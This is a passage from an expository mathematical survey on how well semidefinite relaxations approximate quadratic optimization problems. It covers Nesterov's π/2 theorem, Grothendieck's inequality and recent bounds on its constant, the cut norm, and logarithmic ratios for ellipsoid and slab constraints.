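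The relaxation may assign to each xᵢ the vector uᵢ itself. Its value is then the sum of (uᵢ · uⱼ)² over all pairs, which is n²/2. Nothing better is possible: the largest eigenvalue of A is n/2, so a multiplier of n/2 on each of the n constraints proves an upper bound of n²/2. Hence

SDP/OPT = (n²/2) sin²(π/2n).

The ratio is 1.125 for three vectors, 1.194 for five and 1.224 for ten. Its limit is π²/8, or about 1.234, which is above the 1.138 of Goemans and Williamson but well below 1.571.

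### Why π/2 is nevertheless exact

Reaching the worst case takes more than two dimensions. We can spread N vectors evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, with N very large, and define A in the same way. The best signs again turn every vector to the same side, now of a hyperplane, and the length of the sum is N times the average absolute value of one coordinate of a random unit vector. In high dimension each coordinate is nearly Gaussian with variance 1/d, so its average absolute value is about √(2/(πd)) and OPT is about 2N²/(πd). Using the vectors themselves in the relaxation gives N² times the average square of a coordinate, which is N²/d. The ratio of the relaxation's value to OPT tends to π/2 as d grows.

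Mathematicians knew this long before the relaxation was used in optimization. According to *The positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem with rank constraint* (2009), Alexander Grothendieck gave a series of positive semidefinite matrices that rules out any better constant. The upper bound goes back to a 1974 paper by Ronald Rietz on Grothendieck's inequality. Nesterov turned Rietz's result into a general guarantee for a computable bound.

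For a fixed number of variables the ratio is slightly better. Hildebrand (2021), in *Improving the constant in Nesterov's π/2-theorem*, proved an upper limit γₖ on SDP/OPT that depends on the rank k of the relaxed solution, which is the dimension of the space its vectors span. The case k = 2 shows where the improvement comes from. If all the vectors lie in a plane, an entry of X is the cosine of an angle φ between 0 and π, and

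(2/π) arcsin(cos φ) = 1 − 2φ/π = (8/π²)(cos φ + cos 3φ/9 + cos 5φ/25 + …).

Each cosine on the right, taken over all pairs of vectors, forms a positive semidefinite matrix, because tripling or quintupling every vector's angle gives another set of unit vectors in the plane. The first term alone guarantees 8/π² of SDP, so the ratio is at most π²/8. Nesterov discards the whole cubic term of the arcsine series, but in the plane cos³ φ = ¾ cos φ + ¼ cos 3φ, and keeping the ¾ cos φ part improves the bound. Hildebrand does the same in higher dimensions, with a family of polynomials in place of the cosines.

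Some optimal matrix always has low rank, which gives a bound that depends only on n. A positive semidefinite matrix of rank k can vary in k(k + 1)/2 independent directions without its rank rising, and the n diagonal constraints rule out at most n of them. If a direction remains, one can move an optimal matrix along it without changing the objective until the rank drops. Repeating this gives an optimal X whose rank k satisfies k(k + 1)/2 ≤ n.

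| Rank k | Upper limit γₖ on SDP/OPT | Number of variables n it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 2 | π²/8 ≈ 1.234 | 3–5 |
| 3 | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 | 6–9 |
| 4 | 9π²/64 ≈ 1.388 | 10–14 |
| 6 | 75π²/512 ≈ 1.446 | 21–27 |
| 44 | ≈ 1.553 | 990–1,034 |

The sphere in k dimensions gives exactly γₖ in the limit, so no smaller constant works for solutions of rank k. Knowing n improves the guarantee modestly, and the gain shrinks slowly as n grows. *A sub-constant improvement in approximating the positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem* (2014) had earlier proved that rounding reaches a fraction of about 2/π + 1/(π√(2n)), and that for some problems OPT/SDP exceeds 2/π by at most about n^(−1/3).

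The sphere example does not apply to maximum cut because the diagonal of X contributes a large share of the objective. Rounding leaves the diagonal entries at 1, so their contribution is unchanged. For a graph with total weight W, the diagonal contributes W/2 and SDP is at most W, so rounding preserves at least half of the relaxation's value. In the sphere example, the diagonal contributes only N of the N² terms, a share that goes to zero as the number of vectors grows.

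### Grothendieck's inequality

The second constant ratio over the cube concerns objectives that multiply variables from two separate groups. Let B be any real matrix with m rows and n columns, and

OPT = max Σ Bᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ over all signs x₁, …, xₘ and y₁, …, yₙ.

For fixed y, the best xᵢ is the sign of the i-th entry of By, so OPT is the largest value of Σᵢ |(By)ᵢ| over y in the cube. This value is the norm of B as a map from ℓ∞ (vectors measured by their largest absolute entry) to ℓ1 (vectors measured by the sum of the absolute values of their entries). The relaxation replaces the signs xᵢ and yⱼ with unit vectors uᵢ and vⱼ. Grothendieck proved in 1953 that SDP ≤ K · OPT, with one constant K for matrices of every size. The smallest such constant is the Grothendieck constant K_G.

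Nesterov's theorem does not cover this case. Replacing y with −y reverses the sign of the objective, so the objective is indefinite as a quadratic form in x and y together unless B = 0. If B is square and positive semidefinite, however, the two problems coincide, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that one may take x = y without loss. The worst ratio over such matrices is π/2.

The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) illustrates the difference. Its objective is x₁(y₁ + y₂) + x₂(y₁ − y₂). With signs, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so OPT = 2. With vectors, the maximum is 2√2. It is reached at u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0, 1), v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, where each of the four terms contributes 1/√2. The ratio is √2, or about 1.414, whereas no positive semidefinite objective in four variables can have a ratio above 1.234. According to MathWorld's *Grothendieck's Constant*,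 √2 is the worst ratio for matrices of any size as long as the vectors lie in a plane.

Jean-Louis Krivine's proof from 1977 shows how having two groups makes up for the lack of semidefiniteness. Rounding turns an inner product t into an average of (2/π) arcsin t. Krivine changes the vectors before rounding so that the arcsine cancels. Suppose there are unit vectors u′ᵢ and v′ⱼ with

u′ᵢ · v′ⱼ = sin(c uᵢ · vⱼ)

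for some number c between 0 and π/2. Rounding these gives signs whose product averages exactly (2c/π) uᵢ · vⱼ. Every term of the objective then shrinks by the same factor, whatever its sign, and nothing has to be discarded. The average value is (2c/π) · SDP, so SDP/OPT ≤ π/(2c).

The new vectors come from the series sin(ct) = ct − (ct)³/6 + (ct)⁵/120 − …. For each odd k, all products of k coordinates of u form one long vector, and the same products for v form another. The inner product of these two vectors is (u · v)ᵏ. The new vector for u joins its long vectors end to end, each scaled by √(cᵏ/k!). The new vector for v has the same form, but with the sign of every second block reversed. The inner product of the two new vectors is then sin(c u · v). Each has squared length c + c³/6 + c⁵/120 + … = sinh c, which equals 1 when c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.8814. Krivine's bound is therefore π/(2 ln(1 +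 √2)), or about 1.7822.

The minus signs are possible only because the objective contains no product of two x's or two y's. If both sides had to use the same vector, its inner product with itself would have to include the negative terms, and the method would fail for the same reason the arcsine argument fails for indefinite A.

### The value of the constant

Krivine conjectured that his upper bound of 1.7822 was the exact value of the Grothendieck constant. *The Grothendieck constant is strictly smaller than Krivine's bound* (Braverman, Makarychev and colleagues, 2011) disproved this with rounding schemes that use several random projections of each vector instead of one, but the improvement was too small to state as a number. The lower bound stood at 1.6769 for decades. In March 2026, *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound* raised it by 10⁻¹².

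Much larger improvements followed within months. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, proved that K_G is at least 6π/11, which established that its first decimal is 7. They worked with an AI research system over a long period, and *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (2026) describes that work and gives the sharper of their two upper bounds. They proved the lower bound by showing that no rounding scheme of Krivine's general type can do better than 6π/11, rather than by constructing a hard matrix. This gives a lower bound on K_G because Naor and Regev had proved that such schemes come arbitrarily close to K_G.

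*Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant* (Heilman, Jones and Malavolta, 2026) then searched for hard problems and rounding schemes together. The two are dual to each other, so the best sign assignments for a hard problem supply the functions for a good rounding scheme, and the weaknesses of a scheme indicate a harder problem. The paper proves that K_G lies between 1.773 and 1.7799, and its numerical search suggests about 1.779. *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality* (Peng, 2026) lowered the upper bound slightly, using a sign function of five Gaussian variables. The earliest values in the table come from the online list *The real Grothendieck constant*.

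| Date | Who | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Grothendieck | 1.5707 | 2.3013 |
| 1974 | Rietz | | 2.261 |
| 1977 | Krivine | | 1.7823 |
| 1984, 1991 | Davie; Reeds | 1.6769 | |
| August 2026 | Saha and colleagues | 1.7135 | 1.7819 |
| October 2026 | Heilman and colleagues | 1.773 | 1.7799 |
| October 2026 | Peng | | 1.779872 |

The new upper limits change little for anyone using the relaxation as a bound, since going from 1.7822 to 1.7799 improves the guarantee by 0.13 percent. The new lower limits are more informative. They show that the relaxation's worst-case ratio is at least 12.8 percent higher for bilinear problems than for semidefinite ones.

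### Alon and Naor's algorithm

Alon and Naor (2006), in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck's Inequality*, turned the inequality into an algorithm for approximating the cut norm of a matrix. To define the cut norm, choose some rows and some columns and sum the entries where they meet. The cut norm is the largest absolute value this sum can take. Many algorithms for dense graphs need this number, but there are too many choices of rows and columns to try them all.

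Khot and Naor (2011), in *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization*, relate the cut norm to an optimization over signs. Adding one row and one column to the matrix so that every row and column sums to zero leaves the cut norm unchanged. Any choice of rows and columns then divides the enlarged matrix into four blocks. If the chosen block has total s, the blocks beside and below it each have total −s, and the diagonally opposite block has total s. Giving the chosen rows and columns the sign 1 and the others −1 makes the bilinear objective 4s. The cut norm is therefore exactly a quarter of the enlarged matrix's norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ1.

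Dividing the SDP value of the enlarged matrix by 4 gives an upper bound on the cut norm that is at most K_G times the true value. Finding the rows and columns also requires rounding the SDP solution. Alon and Naor's rounding method guarantees a choice that reaches more than 0.56 of the cut norm, in line with Krivine's constant (1/1.7822 ≈ 0.561).

They also proved that approximating the cut norm is MAX SNP hard, so no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close unless P = NP. Khot and Naor report that under the Unique Games Conjecture, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio below K_G, which is a much stronger limit. The conjecture also implies that π/2 is the best possible ratio for positive semidefinite objectives.

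### Constraints on the squares

In both theorems, as in maximum cut, each constraint involves a single squared variable, and rounding always satisfies it. Constraints may also combine several squares. *Semidefinite Programming Relaxations of Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization*, a chapter by Nesterov, Wolkowicz and Ye, treats problems in which the list of squares (x₁², …, xₙ²) must lie in a bounded convex set, such as the set where x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 1 and x₂² + x₃² ≤ 1. The relaxation places the same condition on the diagonal of X.

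The ratios π/2 and K_G still hold after this change. Let dᵢ be the square root of Xᵢᵢ, and round to the vector with entries dᵢ or −dᵢ, choosing the signs at random as before. The squares of its entries are exactly the diagonal entries of X, so it satisfies every constraint, however many there are. Multiplying Aᵢⱼ by dᵢdⱼ keeps a positive semidefinite matrix positive semidefinite and a bilinear objective bilinear, so the earlier bounds apply to the rescaled matrix.

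The objective must either be positive semidefinite or contain only products of a variable from one group with a variable from another. Bounding the largest gradient of a network with one hidden layer leads to such problems.

However, rounding can violate a constraint that involves a product of two variables, even one as simple as (x₁ + x₂)² ≤ 1. The relaxation accepts X₁₁ = X₂₂ = 1 and X₁₂ = −1/2, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The two vectors are then 120 degrees apart, and a random hyperplane leaves them on the same side with probability 1/3. When it does, both signs agree, (x₁ + x₂)² is 4, and the rounded vector is not feasible. Halving the vector restores feasibility, but this divides the objective by 4. With many such constraints, a random draw is more likely to violate at least one of them badly, and the vector has to be scaled down enough to correct the worst violation.

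## Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky: a ratio that grows with the logarithm

A constraint xᵀAᵢx ≤ 1 with a positive semidefinite Aᵢ confines x to a solid ellipsoid centered at the origin. If Aᵢ has zero eigenvalues, the ellipsoid is infinitely long in some directions. The constraint (x₁ + x₂)² ≤ 1, for instance, leaves a slab between two parallel planes. Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky (1999), in *On maximization of quadratic form over intersection of ellipsoids with common center*, limited the approximation ratio for problems with m constraints of this kind:

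maximize xᵀAx subject to xᵀAᵢx ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, m.

The objective A may be any symmetric matrix, indefinite or not. Every Aᵢ must be positive semidefinite (the approximate S-lemma of Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, allows one exception). The sum of the Aᵢ must have only positive eigenvalues, which keeps the feasible set bounded. Under these conditions

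SDP ≤ 2 ln(2m²) · OPT.

Neither the number of variables nor the shapes of the ellipsoids affect this limit. It is 10.6 for ten constraints and 38.2 for ten thousand.

Engineers often describe uncertainty as an intersection of ellipsoids. In *Robust affine control of linear stochastic systems*, Kotsalis and Lan (2018) do this for the disturbances acting on a control system, and a similar logarithmic factor limits how far their convex method can be from optimal.

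Handling linear terms in the objective requires only one extra constraint, so the theorem applies with m + 1 constraints. To maximize xᵀAx + 2bᵀx, we can add a variable s with s² ≤ 1 and maximize xᵀAx + 2s·bᵀx instead. Replacing x with −x reverses the sign of bᵀx and leaves everything else unchanged, so the new variable doesn't raise the optimum.

### The proof

The version below follows Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Lectures on Modern Convex Optimization* (2000). Let X be an optimal matrix of the relaxation and V its positive semidefinite square root.

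The matrix VAV is symmetric, so there is a rotation U for which D = UᵀVAVU is diagonal. The diagonal entries of D add up to ⟨A, X⟩, which is SDP. Now draw a vector ζ of independent random signs and set x = VUζ. Then

xᵀAx = ζᵀDζ = Σ Dⱼⱼζⱼ² = SDP,

because every ζⱼ² is 1. The objective takes the value SDP on every draw, with no randomness left in it. This is why the theorem needs no assumption about A. In Nesterov's proof the rounding changes the objective, and A must be positive semidefinite to keep the change under control.

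Only the constraint values are now random. Let Bᵢ = UᵀVAᵢVU, so that xᵀAᵢx = ζᵀBᵢζ. This matrix is positive semidefinite, and its trace is ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ ≤ 1. The average of ζᵀBᵢζ is the trace of Bᵢ, so x satisfies each constraint on average. The proof also needs a bound on the probability that a constraint value exceeds some t > 1.

Split Bᵢ into a sum of matrices bbᵀ, one for each unit of its rank. The squared lengths ‖b‖² add up to at most 1. If ζᵀBᵢζ exceeds t, then at least one of the vectors b must satisfy (b · ζ)² > t‖b‖². For a single b and any number c, the average of exp(c b · ζ) is the product of the numbers cosh(cbⱼ), which is at most exp(c²‖b‖²/2). Choosing the best c gives

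probability that (b · ζ)² ≥ t‖b‖² is at most 2e^(−t/2).

Some optimal X has rank at most m. With this X, each Bᵢ has at most m terms, so each constraint value exceeds t with probability at most 2m·e^(−t/2). The probability that at least one of the m values exceeds t is at most the sum of these bounds, 2m²·e^(−t/2). If t is larger than 2 ln(2m²), this sum is below 1, so some sign vector keeps every constraint value at or below t. Dividing the resulting x by √t makes it feasible and gives an objective value of SDP/t. So OPT ≥ SDP/t for every t above 2 ln(2m²), which proves the theorem.

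The number of constraints matters because the proof adds up their failure probabilities. (Here it also enters through the rank of X, but a better tail estimate removes that dependence.) Over the cube, rounding never violates a constraint, so there are no failure probabilities to add. The logarithm appears because the failure probability falls exponentially as t grows, so multiplying the number of constraints by ten raises the necessary t by only a fixed amount.

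### Better constants and the rank bound

A later edition of the same lectures, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2023), treats each Bᵢ as a whole instead of splitting it. For any positive semidefinite B with trace at most 1 and any s between 0 and 1/2,

average of exp(s ζᵀBζ) ≤ 1/√(1 − 2s).

If the entries of ζ were Gaussian, the average would be the product of 1/√(1 − 2sμ) over the eigenvalues μ of B. Using signs instead can only lower it, and the product is largest when one eigenvalue equals the trace and the rest are zero. At s = 1/3 this maximum is √3, so the left-hand side of any given constraint exceeds t with probability at most √3·e^(−t/3). Summing over the m constraints shows that the ratio is at most 3 ln(√3 m). The same bound holds when the right-hand sides, instead of all being 1, can together form any vector (t₁, …, tₘ) in a suitable convex set.

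Choosing s to suit t does better still. With 2s = 1 − 1/t, the failure probability of one constraint is at most √t·e^(−(t−1)/2), and m of these add up to less than 1 if t − 1 − ln t > 2 ln m. The value

t = 2 ln m + 2√(ln m) + 1

satisfies this for m > 1, because t equals 1 + u + u²/2 for u = 2√(ln m), which is less than eᵘ. For m = 1 the formula gives exactly 1, in agreement with the S-lemma, by which the relaxation of a problem with a single constraint is exact. The original formula gives 1.39 there.

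For slabs, |aᵢᵀx| ≤ 1, a shorter argument gives a smaller constant. Draw x from a Gaussian distribution with covariance X. Since the problem is homogeneous, every x satisfies

xᵀAx ≤ OPT · (largest of the values (aᵢᵀx)²).

Averaging both sides turns the left side into SDP, so SDP/OPT is at most the average of the largest constraint value. Each aᵢᵀx is a Gaussian variable with variance at most 1, and the largest of m squared Gaussians averages roughly 2 ln m. Replacing the largest value by a p-th power mean gives a precise bound of m^(2/p) · σₚ², where σₚ is the p-th root of the average of |g|ᵖ for a standard Gaussian g. The 2000 lectures show that σₚ² ≤ 1 + (p − 2)/e, and setting p = 2 ln m gives a ratio of at most 2 ln m + 0.72 for m ≥ 3.

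The ratio is also at most r, the rank of X, and the proof uses no probability. X is a sum of r matrices yyᵀ. Each y is feasible, because yᵀAᵢy is one of r nonnegative terms that add up to ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ ≤ 1. The r objective values yᵀAy add up to SDP, so one of them, and hence the true optimum, is at least SDP/r.

The argument that gave low-rank solutions over the cube works for any m linear constraints on X. In *Semidefinite Relaxation Bounds for Indefinite Homogeneous Quadratic Optimization*, He, Luo and colleagues (2018) use it to get a solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m, which implies r < √(2m). They note that a computer can find such a solution in polynomial time.

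| Constraints m | 2 ln(2m²) | 2 ln m + 2√(ln m) + 1 | Slabs only: 2 ln m + 0.72 | Largest rank r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 14.5 | 9.9 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 29.0 | 20.1 | 14.5 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 38.2 | 25.5 | 19.1 | 140 |

For fewer than 120 general ellipsoids, the rank bound is the best of these. Beyond a few hundred, it is much worse than the logarithmic bounds. The formulas in the second and third columns do not apply to the network with 3,000 hidden neurons described earlier, because the ReLU equations are indefinite. If they did apply, they would give 39 and 26 for its 12,784 constraints.

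### Why the logarithm is necessary

Nemirovski and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant factor, no bound in terms of m can improve on the logarithm. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski add that this remains true when every constraint is a slab. Adding up failure probabilities is often wasteful, since the failures may overlap, but even a cleverer proof could not give a constant bound like the one for the cube.

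The plane already shows the difficulty. Take m unit vectors aᵢ at the angles 0, π/m, 2π/m and so on, and

maximize ‖x‖² subject to |aᵢᵀx| ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, m.

The slabs intersect in a regular polygon with 2m sides around the unit circle. Its corners lie at distance 1/cos(π/(2m)) from the center, so OPT = 1/cos²(π/(2m)). In the relaxation, the identity matrix is a feasible X because aᵢᵀaᵢ = 1, and its objective value is 2. Equal multipliers of 2/m prove that no X does better. The ratio is 1.5 for three slabs and 1.707 for four, and it tends to 2 as m grows. With four slabs it already exceeds Nesterov's π/2. His theorem does not apply here, even though the objective is positive semidefinite, because the constraints do not all restrict squares of separate variables.

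In more dimensions the ratio has no limit. Choose unit vectors a₁, …, aₘ in k dimensions so that every point of the unit sphere lies within distance 1/2 of one of them. A standard volume argument shows that 5ᵏ vectors are enough. Any x then has |aᵢᵀx| ≥ (7/8)‖x‖ for some i, so a feasible x has length at most 8/7, and OPT is between 1 and 1.31. The identity matrix is again feasible for the relaxation, where its value is k. Hence

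SDP/OPT ≥ 0.76k ≥ 0.47 ln m.

No rounding method can help here, because a vector would need length √k to match the relaxation's value, and every vector of that length badly violates some slab.

Allowing larger gaps between the vectors shows that even the factor 2 in 2 ln m is the right one. Suppose every point of the sphere only has to lie within an angle φ of some aᵢ or −aᵢ. Then OPT is at most 1/cos²φ. A random direction lies this close to a given point with a probability of about sinᵏφ, so roughly (1/sin φ)ᵏ random directions suffice, apart from factors that grow only polynomially in k. For large k the ratio is therefore close to or above

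(cos²φ / ln(1/sin φ)) · ln m.

The factor in front of ln m is 1.74 at 60 degrees and 1.97 at 80 degrees, and it approaches 2 as φ approaches 90 degrees. No proof can lower the leading term 2 ln m for slabs, and therefore none can for ellipsoids.

These constructions need a very large k to come close to the limit. A smaller family allows exact calculation. Let the aᵢ be all nonzero vectors in k dimensions with entries 0, 1 and −1, each scaled to length 1, counting a vector and its negative once. This gives m = (3ᵏ − 1)/2 slabs, which for k = 2 form the octagon above. The constraints require that, for each s, the s largest absolute entries of x add up to at most √s. The longest such x has entries 1, √2 − 1, √3 − √2, …, √k − √(k−1), and SDP is exactly k. The last column of the table gives the smaller of the slab bound and the rank bound for the same m.

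| Dimension k | Constraints m | OPT | SDP/OPT | Proved limit for m slabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.172 | 1.707 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.273 | 2.357 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.344 | 2.975 | 8 |
| 6 | 364 | 1.446 | 4.150 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 3,280 | 1.518 | 5.272 | 16.9 |

OPT grows slowly with k in this family, so the ratio is only of order ln m/ln ln m. Still, with 3,280 constraints, all of them convex, the relaxation's value is more than five times the true optimum.

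### Indefinite objectives over the cube

The cube xᵢ² ≤ 1 is an intersection of n slabs, so the results above apply to it with m = n. They do not improve on Nesterov's constant of π/2 when the objective is positive semidefinite, but they also cover indefinite objectives, for which his theorem fails. Before the general theorem appeared, Nesterov's *Global Quadratic Optimization via Conic Relaxation* (1998) proved a ratio of e ln n for maximizing an indefinite form over the n-dimensional unit box.

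That result came from studying the sets Σ|xᵢ|ᵖ ≤ 1, which change gradually from a ball at p = 2 into the cube as p grows. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove his limits for both kinds of objective by a different method. At p = 2 the relaxation is exact. As p grows, the limit on the ratio for positive semidefinite objectives rises from 1 to π/2 and no further. For indefinite objectives the limit is σₚ², which is 1.73 at p = 4 and 3.94 at p = 10, and keeps growing in proportion to p. The logarithm of n appears because the cube is not much larger than the set with p = 2 ln n.

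The slabs of the previous examples can be turned into an indefinite objective over the cube. Take m unit vectors aᵢ in k dimensions, spread evenly enough that the sum of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Introduce a variable yᵢ for each product aᵢᵀx. The constraints become yᵢ² ≤ 1, so y lies in the m-dimensional cube. However, y must also lie in the k-dimensional subspace of vectors whose entries have the form aᵢᵀx. Let P be the projection onto this subspace, and enforce the condition with a penalty:

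maximize ‖Py‖² − L‖y − Py‖² subject to yᵢ² ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, m.

For very large L, the best y is nearly in the subspace, and OPT is close to m/k times the optimum of the slab problem. The relaxation can use the matrix with entries aᵢ · aⱼ, for which the penalty is zero and the value is m. The ratio therefore approaches k divided by the slab problem's optimum, as before. The octagon gives an indefinite objective in four variables with a ratio close to 1.707, and finer sets of vectors give ratios of order ln m.

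This example depends on the large negative diagonal entries of the objective, which lower its value at the corners of the cube. Many applications restrict each variable to ±1. Then every xᵢ² is 1, so the diagonal only adds a constant and is usually set to zero. With a zero diagonal, the average of xᵀAx over all sign vectors is 0, so OPT cannot be negative. The objective is also linear in each variable separately, so its maximum over the whole cube equals its maximum over the corners.

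Several works give a logarithmic upper bound for this version, including Megretski's *Relaxations of Quadratic Programs in Operator Theory and System Analysis* (2001). In 2004, Moses Charikar and Anthony Wirth gave a simple rounding algorithm. It draws a Gaussian vector with covariance X, divides it by a number T of order √(ln n), and replaces any entry outside the interval from −1 to 1 with the nearer endpoint. Dividing by T lowers the average objective by a factor of T², which is of order ln n. With this T, entries fall outside the interval so rarely that replacing them hardly changes the average objective. The algorithm then sets each variable to an independent random sign whose mean is the corresponding entry. This leaves the average objective unchanged because no variable is multiplied by itself.

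In 2005, Noga Alon, Konstantin Makarychev, Yury Makarychev and Assaf Naor settled an open question by proving that the logarithm is necessary for signs with a zero diagonal, where the worst ratio is of order log n. Their proof gave no explicit example, but Sanjeev Arora and four colleagues soon constructed a problem with a ratio of order log n/log log n. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not it uses this relaxation, can guarantee a ratio below a certain small power of log n, unless all problems in NP have algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial.

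### Replacing n by a property of the graph

A bilinear objective is also indefinite, yet Grothendieck's inequality limits its ratio to about 1.78 for any number of variables. Alon and colleagues explained both results together. Their graph G has a vertex for each variable and an edge between two variables whenever their product appears in the objective. For a bilinear objective, G is bipartite, meaning its vertices form two groups with no edges inside either. If every product may appear, G is the complete graph. The worst ratio over all objectives with a given graph is the Grothendieck constant of that graph.

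Their upper bound uses a number θ that László Lovász introduced in 1979 (in the usual notation, ϑ of the complement of G). It is the smallest θ for which there are unit vectors wᵢ, one per vertex, with

wᵢ · wⱼ = −1/(θ − 1) for every edge {i, j}.

θ is 2 for a bipartite graph with at least one edge, since the two groups can have opposite vectors. It is √5, or about 2.24, for the 5-cycle and n for the complete graph on n vertices. If the vertices can be colored with q colors so that neighbors always differ, then θ is at most q, because q vectors pointing to the corners of a regular simplex have the required inner products. Alon and colleagues proved that the ratio is at most a constant times log θ.

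The role of θ becomes clear from asking how negative the objective can be. Suppose unit vectors uᵢ give the relaxed objective its lowest value, −M. Replace each uᵢ with the longer vector that lists all products of a coordinate of uᵢ with a coordinate of wᵢ. The inner product of two such vectors is (uᵢ · uⱼ)(wᵢ · wⱼ), which for every edge equals −(uᵢ · uⱼ)/(θ − 1). The new vectors therefore give the value M/(θ − 1), and since SDP is the maximum,

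M ≤ (θ − 1) · SDP.

This limits the damage from cutting off large Gaussian entries. If one cuts them off at T and −T before dividing by T, the removed part of each entry has a mean square of at most e^(−T²/2). Treating the removed parts as vectors of length ρ ≤ e^(−T²/4), one finds that the relaxed objective loses at most

2ρ(SDP + M) + ρ²M ≤ (2ρθ + ρ²θ) · SDP.

With T² = 4 ln(8θ), ρ is at most 1/(8θ) and the loss is at most 27 percent of SDP. Dividing by T reduces the value by a factor of T², so the ratio is at most a constant times log θ. For the complete graph, T must grow with n because the objective's minimum can be much larger in absolute value than its maximum. For example, if all coefficients are −1 and n is even, the minimum is −n(n − 1), reached when all signs are equal, and the maximum is n.

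Alon and colleagues also proved a lower bound. The ratio is at least a constant times the logarithm of the size of the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. The two bounds match up to a constant factor for many graphs, including complete graphs. Planar graphs need at most four colors, so their ratio is bounded however many vertices they have. If each vertex has at most d edges, d + 1 colors suffice, so the ratio has a bound that depends only on d. A problem with a million variables can therefore have a good guarantee if each variable interacts with only a few others.

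This refinement concerns the objective and assumes that the only constraints are those of the cube. In the slab examples, the objective ‖x‖² contains no products of different variables, but the ratio still grows with ln m because the variables interact through the constraints.

### Other centers and other directions

The logarithm also depends on the ellipsoids having a common center. If they have different centers, their constraints contain linear terms, and replacing x with −x can turn a feasible vector into an infeasible one. Random signs are then much less useful. *Further Results on Approximating Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization by Semidefinite Programming Relaxation* (2003) covers ellipsoids that all contain the point 0 in their interior. Its bound on the ratio is

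(√m + γ)²/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is 0 if all the centers are at 0 and approaches 1 as the point 0 approaches the boundary of one of the ellipsoids. Even at γ = 0 this equals m, far above the logarithm, and for γ close to 1 it is larger still.

Reversing the inequalities makes the worst-case ratio grow even faster. The problem is then to minimize ‖x‖² subject to xᵀAᵢx ≥ 1 for i = 1, …, m, again with positive semidefinite Aᵢ. The relaxation of a minimization problem gives a lower bound, so the ratio is now OPT/SDP. According to He and colleagues, Luo and others proved that this ratio is at most 27m²/π and that it does grow as m² in the worst case.

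The evenly spaced vectors in the plane show this too. The constraints are now |aᵢᵀx| ≥ 1, and the identity matrix is again an optimal X for the relaxation, with value 2. But some aᵢ is always nearly perpendicular to x, so x must be very long to satisfy that vector's constraint. The true optimum is 1/sin²(π/(2m)), or about 4m²/π². For 100 constraints that is 4,053, and the ratio is about 2,026. For maximization with the same 100 vectors and the inequalities reversed, the ratio is just under 2.

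The difference comes from how likely rounding is to fail. In the maximization problem, it fails when a Gaussian variable is unusually large, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the square of the threshold. In the minimization problem, it fails when a Gaussian variable is too close to zero. The probability that the variable's square is below a small number δ is about √δ, up to a constant, which falls much more slowly. For m such probabilities to sum to less than 1, δ must be of order 1/m², and the vector has to be scaled up accordingly. He and colleagues mention simulations in which the ratios were typically close to 1, so random problems can have much better ratios than these worst cases.

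The table sets the hypotheses against the growth of the ratio. In the last row the ratio is OPT/SDP.

| Constraints | Objective | Limit on the ratio | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| xᵢ² = 1 | cuts with nonnegative weights | 1.138 | none |
| xᵢ² ≤ 1 | positive semidefinite | π/2 ≈ 1.571 | none |
| xᵢ² = 1 | products between two groups of variables | about 1.78 | none |
| xᵢ² = 1 | products along the edges of a graph, zero diagonal | constant × log θ | at most with log θ |
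| xᵢ² ≤ 1, n variables | any quadratic form | 2 ln n + 0.72 | ln n |
| m ellipsoids with a common center | any quadratic form | 2 ln m + 2√(ln m) + 1 | ln m |
| m ellipsoids with different centers, all containing 0 in the interior | any quadratic function | (√m + γ)²/(1 − γ)² | at most with m, for fixed γ |
| xᵀAᵢx ≥ 1, with Aᵢ positive semidefinite | minimize ‖x‖² | 27m²/π | m² |

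## Indefinite constraints: why general networks have no finite ratio

The logarithmic theorem assumes that every constraint matrix is positive semidefinite. Its proof draws a vector ζ of random signs, and each constraint xᵀAᵢx ≤ 1 becomes ζᵀBᵢζ ≤ 1 for a matrix Bᵢ with trace at most 1. A positive semidefinite Bᵢ has nonnegative eigenvalues that add up to at most 1, so none exceeds 1 and ζᵀBᵢζ rarely rises far above 1. In an indefinite Bᵢ, large positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace. For example, the 2-by-2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and 1,000 in the other two entries has trace 0, which satisfies the relaxed constraint, but ζᵀBᵢζ is either 2,000 or −2,000.

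### One indefinite constraint

A single constraint of this kind does little harm. In the example, half of the draws give −2,000, which satisfies the constraint. For any Bᵢ, the diagonal entries contribute the trace, at most 1, on every draw, and the products of two different signs contribute 0 on average. The constraint therefore holds whenever the products' total contribution is zero or negative. If that happens with probability at least p, the rest of the proof works as long as the failure probabilities of the other constraints add up to less than p, instead of less than 1.

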